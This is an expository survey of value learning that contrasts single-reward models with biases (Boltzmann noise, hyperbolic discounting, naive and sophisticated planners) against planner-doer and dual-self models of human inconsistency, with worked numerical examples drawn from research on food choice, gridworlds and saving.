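# Single-reward and multiple-self models of people in value learning

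## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and why inconsistency is a problem

Value learning is AI research on how to work out what people want, so that a system acting for them can pursue it. Few people could write down everything they want, so much of this research infers preferences from behaviour, such as the routes people drive, the meals they order, or which of two chatbot answers they prefer. The usual approach assumes that a person has one fixed set of preferences and acts on it more or less well, but human behaviour often doesn't fit this assumption. For example, someone might order kale for next Tuesday's lunch, but on the day eat a donut that is on the table instead. Some researchers account for this inconsistency by keeping a single set of preferences and adding biases that distort the person's choices. Others model the person as several selves or systems, each with its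 own preferences.

### Rewards, policies and discounting

A reward function is a numerical score of how much an agent wants each outcome. For single choices, it is usually called a utility function. The standard model of a sequential decision problem, where choices have consequences over time, is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. In the canteen, a state might be "Tuesday noon, kale ordered, donut on the table", and the actions "eat the kale" and "eat the donut". A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or assigns probabilities to the actions.

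Later rewards usually count for less. Under exponential discounting, a reward that arrives t steps from now gets the weight γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 per day, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes tomorrow and 8.1 if it comes the day after. The value of taking action a in state s, written Q(s, a), is the expected sum of discounted rewards from taking that action and choosing optimally from then on. An optimal policy always takes the action with the highest Q.

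### Running the model backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for the reward function behind a person's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. IRL needs an assumption about how the person's preferences produce their choices, which researchers call a behavioural model. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) define this model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Inverting the model means finding the reward functions for which it returns the policy the person follows.

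Economists were inferring preferences from behaviour in much the same way, under the name of dynamic discrete choice, more than a decade before computer scientists took up inverse reinforcement learning. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find the mathematics nearly identical. The largest published application they know of inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

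How accurate the inferred reward function must be depends on its purpose. Any function that produces good driving is enough for imitating a driver, but if the goal is to learn what someone wants, a function that predicts their behaviour while misrepresenting their preferences is a failure. Skalse and Abate (2024) begin their analysis with this distinction in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They add that a complete account of how human preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions in psychology, cognitive science, decision science and artificial intelligence, so no realistic model will be entirely free of error.

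The most common one is Boltzmann rationality. It lets people make errors, but fewer of them when more is at stake:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), with the sum running over all available actions a′.

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best one.

Suppose a learner watches someone choose between kale and a donut at ten lunches, with both on the table, and the person takes the kale eight times. In a single choice the Q-values are just utilities, and for two options the formula reduces to

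ln [P(kale) / P(donut)] = β [u(kale) − u(donut)].

The observed odds are 8 to 2 in favour of the kale, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, so with β = 1 the kale is worth about 1.39 units more than the donut. Ten lunches is a small sample, but this record is 4,096 times as likely if the kale is ahead by 1.39 as it is if the donut is ahead by 1.39, though only about seven times as likely as under indifference. The calculation gives only the difference between the utilities, not their levels, and that difference depends on the assumed β. With β = 2, the same ten lunches give a gap of about 0.69.

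The two donuts in that record can be read in two ways, and both give the same formula. Much of machine learning treats them as mistakes. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person chose correctly every time, and the donuts reflect something the observer could not see, such as a bad night's sleep.

Boltzmann rationality remains the default model of human choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's comparisons between pairs of outputs. Standard practice there is to use a single fixed β to represent how noisy all the feedback is. The formula also doesn't explain where the errors come from. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), it describes an inability to optimise and is not in itself a model of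 learning or exploration. The default can also make predictions less accurate, even where temptation plays no obvious part. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, note that standard IRL assumes people add up rewards over the whole future. When they let the planning distance be short and vary with the situation, their model predicted 64.7 percent of people's moves in a simulated road-crossing task, compared with 54.9 percent for the standard model.

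### The kale and the donut

A preference reversal occurs when someone prefers one option when choosing in advance and another when it is at hand. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, produced reversals in the field. They offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a choice of fruit, crisps, nuts and chocolate bars as a free snack to be delivered a week later. When they brought the snacks, they let everyone choose again. According to Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger (2014), in *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice*, 50.5 percent chose something unhealthy in advance and 83 percent did so on the day.

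About 70 of the 99 people who first chose fruit switched to an unhealthy snack, while only about 5 of the 101 who first chose an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. Random error does not explain this difference. If each person had a fixed probability of picking fruit and chose independently each time, about as many people would switch in one direction as in the other. Changing hunger does not explain it either, because Read and van Leeuwen controlled when people chose. Of the 50 people who had just had lunch on both occasions, 37 ordered fruit in advance and about 15 took it on the day.

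The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The experimenters said they had no record of people's earlier choices, and Sadoff and colleagues suspect this made some people feel free to give in. Sadoff and colleagues' own study, with 218 customers of a Chicago grocery shop, found fewer reversals. Customers filled a ten-dollar basket for delivery a week later, when the driver brought four extra foods and offered exchanges. Forty-six customers changed the balance of healthy and unhealthy food in their basket, and 44 of them made it less healthy.

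Exponential discounting cannot produce such a reversal. Let K be the total discounted value of eating the kale, counted from the moment of eating and including any later health benefit, and let D be the same total for the donut. The person compares K with D at the table, and γ^7 K with γ^7 D seven days earlier. Both values are multiplied by the same factor, so the larger one stays larger. With Boltzmann noise, the smaller gap between the discounted values makes the advance choice more random, but the option with the higher value is still more likely to be chosen.

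In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1956) proved that a person who weights each future date by its distance from the present will always stick to their plans only if they discount exponentially, meaning that each extra unit of delay cuts the weight by the same proportion. For example, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the decision in 1957 only if the relative weight of the two years is the same as it was in 1956. Only exponential discounting keeps the relative weight constant for every pair of dates.

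Skalse and Abate give an example of inconsistent preferences. Joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefit has a reward of 30. The person discounts hyperbolically, which means the weight on future rewards falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Here the present step has weight 1, the next 1/2 and the one after 1/3. Before joining, the person values the whole plan at −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so they join. Exercising then becomes the present step, and they value it at −16 + 15 = −1, so they don't exercise.

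Strotz's argument depends on delay, not on calendar dates. Someone may value champagne more on 26 September because it is their birthday, but they can anticipate this and plan for it. Similarly, someone whose reward function makes donuts especially good on Tuesdays would order a donut for Tuesday.

If reward can attach to the act of ordering as well as to the food, then a function that gives a small reward for virtuous orders and a large one for donuts eaten fits the behaviour perfectly. But a fit of this kind is easy to get. Rawat and Rust point out that a learner can always set the reward of each action to the logarithm of its observed frequency, which reproduces the behaviour exactly and generally differs from the true reward. A helpful system would need a reward function over what the person eats and what follows from it, and no function of that kind fits the behaviour.

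A learner that treats the reversals as noise can infer a preference that matches neither the advance choices nor the immediate ones. For simplicity, the fifty Amsterdam employees who had eaten lunch both times can be treated as one chooser with β = 1. Their advance choices put fruit ahead by 1.05 units, and their immediate choices put it behind by 0.85. When the two sets are pooled, 52 of 100 choices went to fruit, which puts it ahead by only 0.08. The learner would conclude that this chooser hardly cares which snack arrives.

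### Paying to have fewer options

People also restrict their own later choices. A commitment device removes an option in advance or attaches a penalty to it. Strotz pointed to Christmas savings clubs, whose low returns make them hard to justify as investments. He also pointed to his own decision to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest.

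In the standard model, a menu, the set of options available at the moment of choice, is worth as much as the best option on it. Removing the donut either lowers that value or leaves it unchanged, so nobody should pay for the removal.

With Boltzmann noise, whether a person can gain from removing an option depends on what the noise represents. The person who takes the kale eight times in ten has utilities of 1.39 for kale and 0 for the donut. If the donut choices were correct responses to unseen circumstances, the economists' formula values the two-item menu at ln 5, or 1.61, and removing the donut loses 0.22. If they were mistakes, the menu yields 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11 on average, and a person who foresees their own mistakes would give up to 0.28 to have the donut removed. The standard model can therefore explain a little commitment by someone who occasionally slips, but not a person who usually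 eats the donut and pays to have it taken away. Boltzmann rationality would assign that person a higher utility for the donut, which implies that they would pay to remove the kale instead.

Many people choose to restrict their own later options when offered the chance. Before the second delivery in Chicago, Sadoff and colleagues asked customers whether the driver should leave the four extra foods behind, and 73 of the 218 said yes. The published version, *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, 2020), covers two delivery programmes and reports that around half of customers took up the offer. The restriction was free in Chicago, so accepting it is weaker evidence of demand than paying for it would be, because customers who did not care might also have said yes. Customers who had reversed their choices were less likely to want the restriction (9 of 46) than those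 who had not (64 of 172). A learner therefore cannot take a request for commitment as a sign that the person would otherwise have given in.

### Two families of answer

Single-reward models keep one reward function and explain inconsistent behaviour as the result of bias, false belief or noise. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) take this approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, using the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats departures from the best choice as random error may predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values. Evans et al. therefore include the bias in the model of behaviour, so that inferring preferences from behaviour accounts for it.

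Multiple-self models drop the assumption that a person has a single reward function, or at least a single way of weighing reward over time. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". Later models use fewer selves, typically a far-sighted planner and a short-sighted doer, or a fast automatic system and a slow deliberate one.

The two families of models differ in what they count as an error. In a single-reward model, at least one of the two lunch choices is a mistake, measured against what the person really wants. Most modellers would call the donut the mistake, but the mathematics equally allows that the person wants donuts and ordered kale to look virtuous. In a multiple-self model, both choices can be correct, each for the self that made it.

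They also differ in how many reward functions the learner has to infer. A single-reward learner infers one utility for kale, one for the donut, and the strength of the bias. A learner that assumes two selves has to infer a pair of utilities or a discount rate for each self, as well as a rule for when each self acts. It has to infer these additional quantities from the same lunches.

The models also differ, finally, on which reward function a helpful system should serve. If there is only one, the system serves it once the learner has separated it from the bias. If there are several, someone still has to decide how to weigh the planner's interests against the doer's. Strotz considered this the same problem as comparing the welfare of different people. He suggested trusting a person's own plans for dates that are not close at hand, which would favour the kale. Skalse and Abate observe, however,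 that even when an agent has a single, fully known reward function, "better policy" no longer has one clear meaning once discounting is not exponential. Their gym member's single reward function does not by itself determine whether the best policy is to exercise or to go home.

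## One reward function with biases added

A single-reward model splits a person into a reward function, which represents what they want, and a planner, which turns that reward function into choices. The planner can have faults, such as giving too much weight to the present, relying on false beliefs or looking only a few steps ahead. The learner assumes a particular kind of fault and looks for the reward function that, combined with that fault, would have produced the observed choices.

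### Discounting with a present bias

Most of this work starts from a fault in discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, an outcome d steps away has the weight 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1 per day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. Thirty days earlier, the same payments are worth 3.23 and 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. The preference reverses because the extra day halves the weight if it starts now but cuts it by only about 3 percent if it starts in thirty days.

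Economists often use quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which is easier to work with because it puts the whole bias into one step. An immediate outcome has weight 1, and an outcome t steps later has weight βδ^t. The factor δ is ordinary exponential discounting, and β, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of every later outcome. (This β is unrelated to the noise parameter β in the Boltzmann formula, which is written α from here on.) As *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) explains, when two options both lie in the future, β applies equally to them, so the person compares them as an exponential discounter would.

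A learner using such a model can work out from the Amsterdam snack choices which snack is better overall. Treated as one chooser with α = 1, the fifty employees who had eaten lunch both times valued fruit 1.05 above the unhealthy snack when ordering and 0.85 below it on the day. Suppose the unhealthy snack gives p more pleasure when eaten, fruit gives a later health benefit h, and δ is 1. At the time of ordering, both the pleasure and the health benefit are in the future, so β(h − p) = 1.05. On the day, the pleasure is immediate and only the health benefit is discounted, so βh − p = −0.85. If β is 0.5, then h is 5.9 and p is 3.8, and fruit is better overall by 2.1. If β is 0.8, then h is 10.8 and p is 9.5, and fruit is better by 1.3.

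With present bias added, one reward function produces both sets of choices, whereas pooling them under Boltzmann noise made the chooser look almost indifferent. These choices don't determine β, but fruit comes out ahead for every value of it, because h − p = 1.05/β. This result follows from the model's assumption that present bias can change the ranking on the day but not the ranking in the order. A learner that uses the model therefore assumes from the start that the order reflects the person's reward function.

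### Naive and sophisticated agents

A discount function is not enough to predict how someone plans, because the value of a first step depends on what they expect to do next. A naive agent assumes it will later weigh the options as it does now, while a sophisticated agent correctly predicts how it will weigh them then.

In Skalse and Abate's gym example, the plan to join and exercise looks worthwhile at first, but exercising no longer does when the time comes. The naive person joins, expecting to exercise, and then stays at home. The sophisticated person foresees staying at home and doesn't join, since they would only lose the fee. Without discounting, the plan is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13 to both of them. A learner that assumed consistent planning could easily mistake the sophisticated person's refusal for a lack of interest in fitness.

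### Inferring tastes, beliefs and bias together

Evans and colleagues turned these two types of agent into a method for inferring preferences. Their starting point is an agent with no bias except Boltzmann noise:

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α EU(a; s))

EU(a; s) = U(s, a) + E[EU(a′; s′)]

C(a; s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, and U is the utility function. The expected utility of an action, EU, is its immediate utility plus the expected utility of what follows. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there, so the agent's plans depend on its predictions about its own behaviour.

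The time-inconsistent agent also keeps track of the delay d between the moment of decision and the step it is thinking about:

C(a; s, d) ∝ exp(α EU(a; s, d))

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(a′; s′, d + 1)]

Whenever the agent actually acts, d is 0. The two types differ only in how they predict a′. The naive agent draws it from C(s′, d + 1), so it assumes it will evaluate the later choice as it does now, from a distance. The sophisticated agent draws it from C(s′, 0), which is how it will choose when it gets there.

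Evans and colleagues illustrate this with a gridworld, a simple map on which an agent moves one square at a time. The map has a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice, who is naive, starts along the shortest route to the cafe, but it passes the second donut store and she goes in. Her path is inefficient whatever she likes best, because the first donut store was closer to where she started. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids the second store and reaches the cafe.

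An example with invented numbers shows why Alice and Beth behave differently. Suppose k is 1, there is no noise, a donut is worth 10 and the cafe is worth 19. The first donut store is 5 steps from the start and the second is 6. The cafe is 8 steps away by the short route and 10 by the detour. At the start, the cafe by the short route is worth 19/9 = 2.11 and the nearer donut 10/6 = 1.67, so Alice sets off for the cafe. One step from the second store, the donut is worth 10/2 = 5 and the cafe, now three steps away, is worth 19/4 = 4.75, so she gets the donut instead. Beth foresees that the short route would lead her to the second donut store, which is worth 10/7 = 1.43 from the start. The detour is worth 19/11 = 1.73, more than either donut store, so she takes it.

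A learner runs the same calculation in reverse. If everything except the cafe's utility is fixed, Alice's path implies the cafe is worth between 15 and 20. Below 15 she would have gone straight to the first donut store, and above 20 she would have walked past the second. Beth's detour narrows the range to between 18.3 and 20. Evans and colleagues' model gives each restaurant one utility on arrival and another a step later, but leads to the same kind of conclusion. If Alice is naive, the cafe must be worth more to her than the donut store, but not so much more that she could resist temptation.

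In practice the learner doesn't know the other quantities either. Evans and colleagues therefore describe an agent by five things: its beliefs about the world, its utilities, its type (consistent, naive or sophisticated), its discount parameter k and its noise parameter α. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each combination θ:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) P(θ)

The first factor on the right is the probability that such an agent would take the observed path. The second is the prior, which Evans and colleagues set uniform over a limited range for each component. They divided the continuous quantities into a grid of values and computed the probability of every combination.

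A learner that infers preferences, beliefs, biases and noise together can compare different explanations for the same behavior. Alice's path could mean that she is naive, or that her choices are very noisy. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth might have been trying to avoid temptation, or she might have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The learner cannot estimate how much she likes noodles without also estimating how likely she thought the shop was to be open.

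The clearest disagreement with the standard approach comes from three episodes in which the same agent chooses the donut store twice and the cafe once. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe. The cafe visit involved a detour like Beth's, which makes little sense for someone who prefers donuts. Someone who prefers the cafe but is tempted by donuts, however, could easily end up in the donut store. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as noise. The probability of 0.59 is not far above even odds, and it rises if the prior makes high levels of noise less likely.

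One weakness of these agents is that they never learn, so Alice would be surprised by the donut store on every trip. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that this model, like several later ones, assumes that a person's policy stays fixed.

### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues tested whether people draw the same conclusions from the same paths. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe, and they knew that the agent had accurate information. They rated four explanations on a scale from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or liking long walks.

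The second experiment removed the earlier trips and the assurance that the agent was well informed. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path in their own words and 40 explained Beth's. Temptation was now a less common explanation than a false belief or a simple preference, such as liking the second donut store better than the first. The model ranked the explanations similarly, because temptation produces these paths only within a narrow range of utilities. The three most plausible explanations were the same for people and the model in both cases.

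In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes with two donut visits and one cafe visit. Fifty-four percent inferred a preference for the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result is compatible with an even split. But it shows that people don't simply count visits, because the donut store had twice as many as the cafe.

These experiments show that the model's inferences about temptation are much like people's, but neither can be checked for accuracy because the agents were fictional and had no actual preferences. Evans and colleagues said that finding a better standard than human judgement was a priority for further work.

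### Learning the bias from data

Accounting for the wrong bias can be harmful. A student might start writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still miss the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, joke that a helpful system might then delete the draft so that the student could have the joy of rewriting it.

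Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing a bias in advance. Behaviour alone is not enough, since Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that some planner can reconcile any reward function with any behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the learner knows the person's reward function in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. Without this second assumption, a learner watching a perfect planner could conclude that the person has the opposite reward function and is trying to minimise it.

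The planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward function and output a policy. In the version with known rewards, Shah and colleagues first trained the network to reproduce a simulated agent's policies on 7,000 gridworlds. They then held the network fixed and, for each of 1,000 new gridworlds, adjusted the reward function until the network's output matched the agent's policy. In the version without known rewards, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal agent and then adjusted the network and the rewards together. Without that initial training, the method recovered almost nothing.

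They tested both versions on twelve kinds of simulated agent, including naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The score is the reward obtained by acting on the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Method | All twelve agents | Naive, no noise | Naive, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choice | 67.0 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
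| Network, assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Network, learned with known rewards | 89.5 | 91.1 | 98.5 |
| Network, learned without known rewards | 86.4 | 87.5 | 75.8 |
| Exact planner, assumes optimal choice | 71.9 | 96.1 | 47.7 |

Among the networks, learning the planner gave better results on average than assuming one. But a network only approximates planning, and for naive agents without noise, an exact planner that ignored the bias did better than a network that had learned it. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their averages are more favourable to learning, at 89.5 against 71.9 for the exact planner, though mainly because the exact planner did so badly with noisy agents. Ignoring present bias lowered the exact planner's results only slightly, probably because a system can collect nearly all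 the reward in these gridworlds if it knows which square is best, and an agent reveals that square by reaching it, however inefficient the route.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) avoid the approximate planner by training a network to infer reward from behaviour without modelling how the behaviour came about. On Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, this method scored close to the maximum for every kind of agent. It also worked on a simulated robot arm when the demonstrations reached towards the goal but never picked anything up. A policy trained on the inferred reward closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true reward.

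The method needs many examples of behaviour paired with the true reward, and the behaviour it is later applied to must be of the same kind. In a simulation, the programmer writes the reward function and can supply as many pairs as necessary, but people's behaviour doesn't come labelled with their true reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that experimenters building a dataset of people's behaviour and rewards would first have to infer the rewards themselves. If they were wrong about people's biases, the dataset would contain the same mistake, and a learner that scored perfectly on it would reproduce it.

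### When a known bias makes behaviour more informative

It seems natural to expect that biases make preferences harder to infer. Chan and colleagues found that they can make it easier, provided the learner knows what the bias is. They started with the standard calculation of how valuable a state is, known as the Bellman update:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Each bias changes one part of the Bellman equation. Replacing the maximum with a softer version gives Boltzmann noise, and distorting the probabilities P gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control. Transforming r can represent loss aversion, and lowering γ or planning only a few steps ahead gives short-sightedness.

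Chan and colleagues simulated agents of each type in 20 small random decision problems and measured how much probability a Bayesian learner gave to the true reward function. For every type of bias except the one based on loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias led to better inference than perfect rationality did. This comparison uses the best strength for each type, and many other strengths made inference worse, so it does not show that bias usually helps.

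A biased agent's behaviour can reveal more about its preferences because it can vary more with them. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whether or not they cared much about speed. A driver who planned three steps ahead also merged if they cared little about speed, but pulled off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. There were four possible reward functions, so identifying the right one with certainty would have gained the learner ln 4, or about 1.39, on the scale Chan and colleagues used. The learner gained 0.004 from watching the driver who planned seven steps ahead, and 0.70, about as much as from ruling out two of the four reward functions, from watching the driver who planned three.

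Alice's walk is informative in the same way. If she never discounted and walked to the cafe, a learner would only find out that she prefers the cafe to donuts. Because she gave in on the way, it also finds out that the preference is not very strong. Noise can also help a learner judge how strong a preference is. A perfectly rational person would choose kale at all ten lunches whether they preferred it slightly or strongly, but under Boltzmann noise a learner can estimate the strength of the preference from the number of donuts they choose. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a learner can infer the reward completely from Boltzmann-rational behaviour but can infer nothing about it from rational behaviour.

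The benefit disappears if the learner has the wrong model. When Chan and colleagues' learner assumed Boltzmann noise but the agent had a systematic bias, the results could be worse than making no inference. For example, a short-sighted agent may walk to a small reward nearby because it cannot see the larger one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann noise concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one. In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough, even if the learner assumed the wrong strength.

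This penalty looks much larger than the one in Shah and colleagues' gridworlds, but they measured how much reward a system collected, while Chan and colleagues measured the probability a learner gave to the true reward function. A system can collect most of the reward with a rough idea of what is best, while a learner that is confident in the wrong reward function scores very badly on Chan and colleagues' measure. All of their agents were simulated, and their hyperbolic discounter is not the 1/(1 + kd) agent either. Its formula divides by a quantity that depends on the value of the future and not on its delay, so the result for that bias does not carry over directly to Alice and Beth.

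Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots can learn more from them. A related paper, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), investigates whether people can be influenced to judge the way a learning algorithm assumes they do.

### Fitting biased planners to people

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from simulated agents. According to Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey, the two main research communities still infer preferences by assuming that people maximise expected reward.

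Kim and colleagues fitted a biased planner to data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The model has one reward function and several policies, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps (2, 3, 5 or 10 in the road-crossing task). Another component estimates how much weight each policy gets in each situation. The bias is limited foresight, and the model has no parameter for present bias.

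The new model also improved on the highway task, where the share of correctly predicted actions rose from 62.9 to 71.8 percent. The inferred rewards changed much less than the predictions. Their correlation with the standard model's rewards was about 0.75 on the road-crossing task and 0.86 on the highway task, only slightly lower than the correlation between repeated runs of the new model. Better prediction is also weak evidence that the reward function is right, because a network that copied people's actions without using a reward function was more accurate than either model on both tasks.

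Kim and colleagues checked the inferred planning depth against questionnaires. On the highway, people whose planning depth changed more near another car reported more motor impulsivity, with a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for task score. The relationship was weaker for road crossing and could have been due to chance. More anxious participants varied their planning depth less, but this relationship weakened after controlling for task score. These results are some evidence that the inferred planner describes something real about a person, but they don't test the inferred reward.

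Economists have fitted present bias to real decisions. According to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), Fang and Wang (2015) studied decisions about mammograms with a quasi-hyperbolic model in which people are partially naive, meaning they foresee only some of their bias. They had to assume that certain circumstances don't affect utility. The 2025 paper, which builds on a method by Abbring and Daljord, assumes that people are sophisticated. It finds the same trade-off as in the snack example: each pair of β and δ that the data don't rule out fits the choices when combined with its own utility function.

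In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) make the problem easier by assuming that the learner already knows the reward and inferring only the bias, which is a driver's tendency to overlook certain objects. They tested this on simulated drivers, some in real traffic scenes. Even with known rewards, dangerous biases were harder to detect than harmless ones. The researchers could easily recover a tendency to overlook traffic cones but had more difficulty with parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that the simulated drivers paid attention to them anyway.

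In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) modeled the choices of language models playing games about cooperation and shared resources. They fitted a single utility function together with discounting, short planning, noise and a tendency to repeat earlier actions. A model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others, which preferences measured with standard economic questionnaires did not do consistently. The researchers had instructed the language models to hold particular priorities, so they could also compare the inferred preferences with the intended ones. These broadly matched, with some differences between games and between models. This check is useful, but researchers can't do it with people because they can't set a person's preferences by instruction.

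### Telling a bias from a preference

Single-reward models rely on the learner being able to tell a bias from a preference. Each method above separates the two using something other than the person's choices, such as a short list of permitted biases, tasks with known rewards, or an assumption about what affects utility.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that one simple kind of bias cannot be detected from a person's actions alone, however long the person is observed. Someone who repeatedly chooses between two options that succeed 80 and 40 percent of the time, but who fails to notice half of the successes, will learn and act exactly like an unbiased person whose options succeed 40 and 20 percent of the time. An observer who sees the actions but not the outcomes can only guess which of the two people they are watching.

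Biechy and colleagues also show that intervening can help detect another bias, confirmation bias, which makes people discount evidence against what they already believe. If the observer makes the person's favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will abandon it, while someone with a strong confirmation bias will probably keep choosing it. The test works because the observer controls the outcomes and knows that the option is failing. It may not work when the bias doesn't depend on what the person believes, as in the example of the unnoticed successes.

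A model can also fit the reversals while assuming the wrong bias. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that a person whose discounting varies at random over time can reverse their choices much as a person with a constant present bias does. More fundamentally, Evans and colleagues treat U as what Alice wants and the discounting set by k as a distortion of it, but the same equations also describe a series of selves who each care most about their own present.

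## Planner-doer, dual-self and dual-process models

Some models assume that a person has more than one self or system. Economists built them to explain why people save too little and pay to avoid temptation, and psychologists to explain how people reason and where they make errors. The models differ in what the selves want, whether they exist at the same time, and how one of them comes to control behavior. A learner that assumes two selves needs an assumption about each of these before it can infer anything.

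### The planner and the doer

In his Nobel lecture, which Chicago Booth published, the economist Richard Thaler recalled a dinner party he gave as a graduate student. His guests ate so many cashews before the meal that he took the bowl away, and everyone thanked him. As economists, they began to wonder why they were happy to lose an option they could have turned down.

Thaler's answer, developed with Hersh Shefrin in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (1981), was that each guest had two selves, a planner and a doer. The doer cares only about pleasure now, while the planner wants to maximize the sum of the doer's pleasures over a lifetime. They agree on how good a cashew tastes and disagree only on how much later pleasures count. Only the doer acts, so the planner has to influence it, much as an employer influences a worker.

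The planner can restrain the doer through willpower or through rules. Thaler describes willpower as something like guilt, which makes the doer stop consuming sooner but also enjoy consumption less. A rule limits what the doer can do, for example by keeping alcohol out of the house. Rules avoid this loss of enjoyment, but they are inflexible and not always available, so people use both rules and willpower.

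In the planner-doer model, self-control results from the planner's decisions, whereas in a hyperbolic model the discount parameter k is fixed for each person. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Richard H. Thaler* (2017) explains that the degree of self-control depends on how hard it is to exert willpower and how effectively a particular person's planner can control the doer. The same person can therefore look patient in one setting and impatient in another.

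Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, gives explicit formulas for a later version of the model. With the parameter values from his numerical example, someone who has m to spend out of income and spends c gets

Z = ln c − 0.15 (m − c)^1.5

The first term is the pleasure of spending, and the second is the displeasure of using willpower to hold back. Suppose a person has an income of 16 and spends 12. The pleasure is ln 12, or 2.48, and the displeasure of not spending the other 4 is 0.15 × 4^1.5, or 1.2. If the employer pays 4 into a pension fund before payday, the person has 12 left, spends all of it and needs no willpower. An observer who saw only the spending could not tell these two cases apart, although in the first the displeasure cancels nearly half of the pleasure.

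The model therefore predicts that compulsory pension saving raises total saving, because people don't cut their other saving by the same amount. The Academy cites a 2014 study by Chetty and colleagues that supports this prediction.

Willpower can take so much effort that behaviour ends up far from the planner's ideal. In Shefrin's example, a person earns 50 over three periods of life, the interest rate is zero, and the planner gives every period equal weight. If willpower took no effort, the planner would always choose to spend 16.67 per period. If the income arrives evenly, this happens without effort. If the person earns 12.5 when young, 35.5 in middle age and 2 when old, the planner settles for spending 11.65, 33.88 and 4.47. Spending evenly would mean saving 53 percent of the middle-age income, and the effort this required would outweigh the benefit. A learner that assumed the spending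 reflected the person's preferences would conclude that this person cares little about old age.

### A long-run self that pays for control

*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2004; final version 2006) extended the idea beyond saving. Its model has one patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves, each of which lives for one period and cares only about that period. In every period, the long-run self first decides how much self-control to use. Self-control changes what the short-run self wants, but using it directly lowers both selves' utility. The short-run self then acts.

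Since the short-run self always does what it now wants most, the long-run self can bring about any action it is willing to pay for. Fudenberg and Levine prove that this game has the same solution as a problem with a single decision-maker, who maximises the discounted sum of

u(chosen option) − Γ [u(most tempting option) − u(chosen option)]

Here u is the pleasure in the current period, and Γ is the control cost of giving up one unit of it. This is the simplest version, in which the total control cost is proportional to the pleasure given up.

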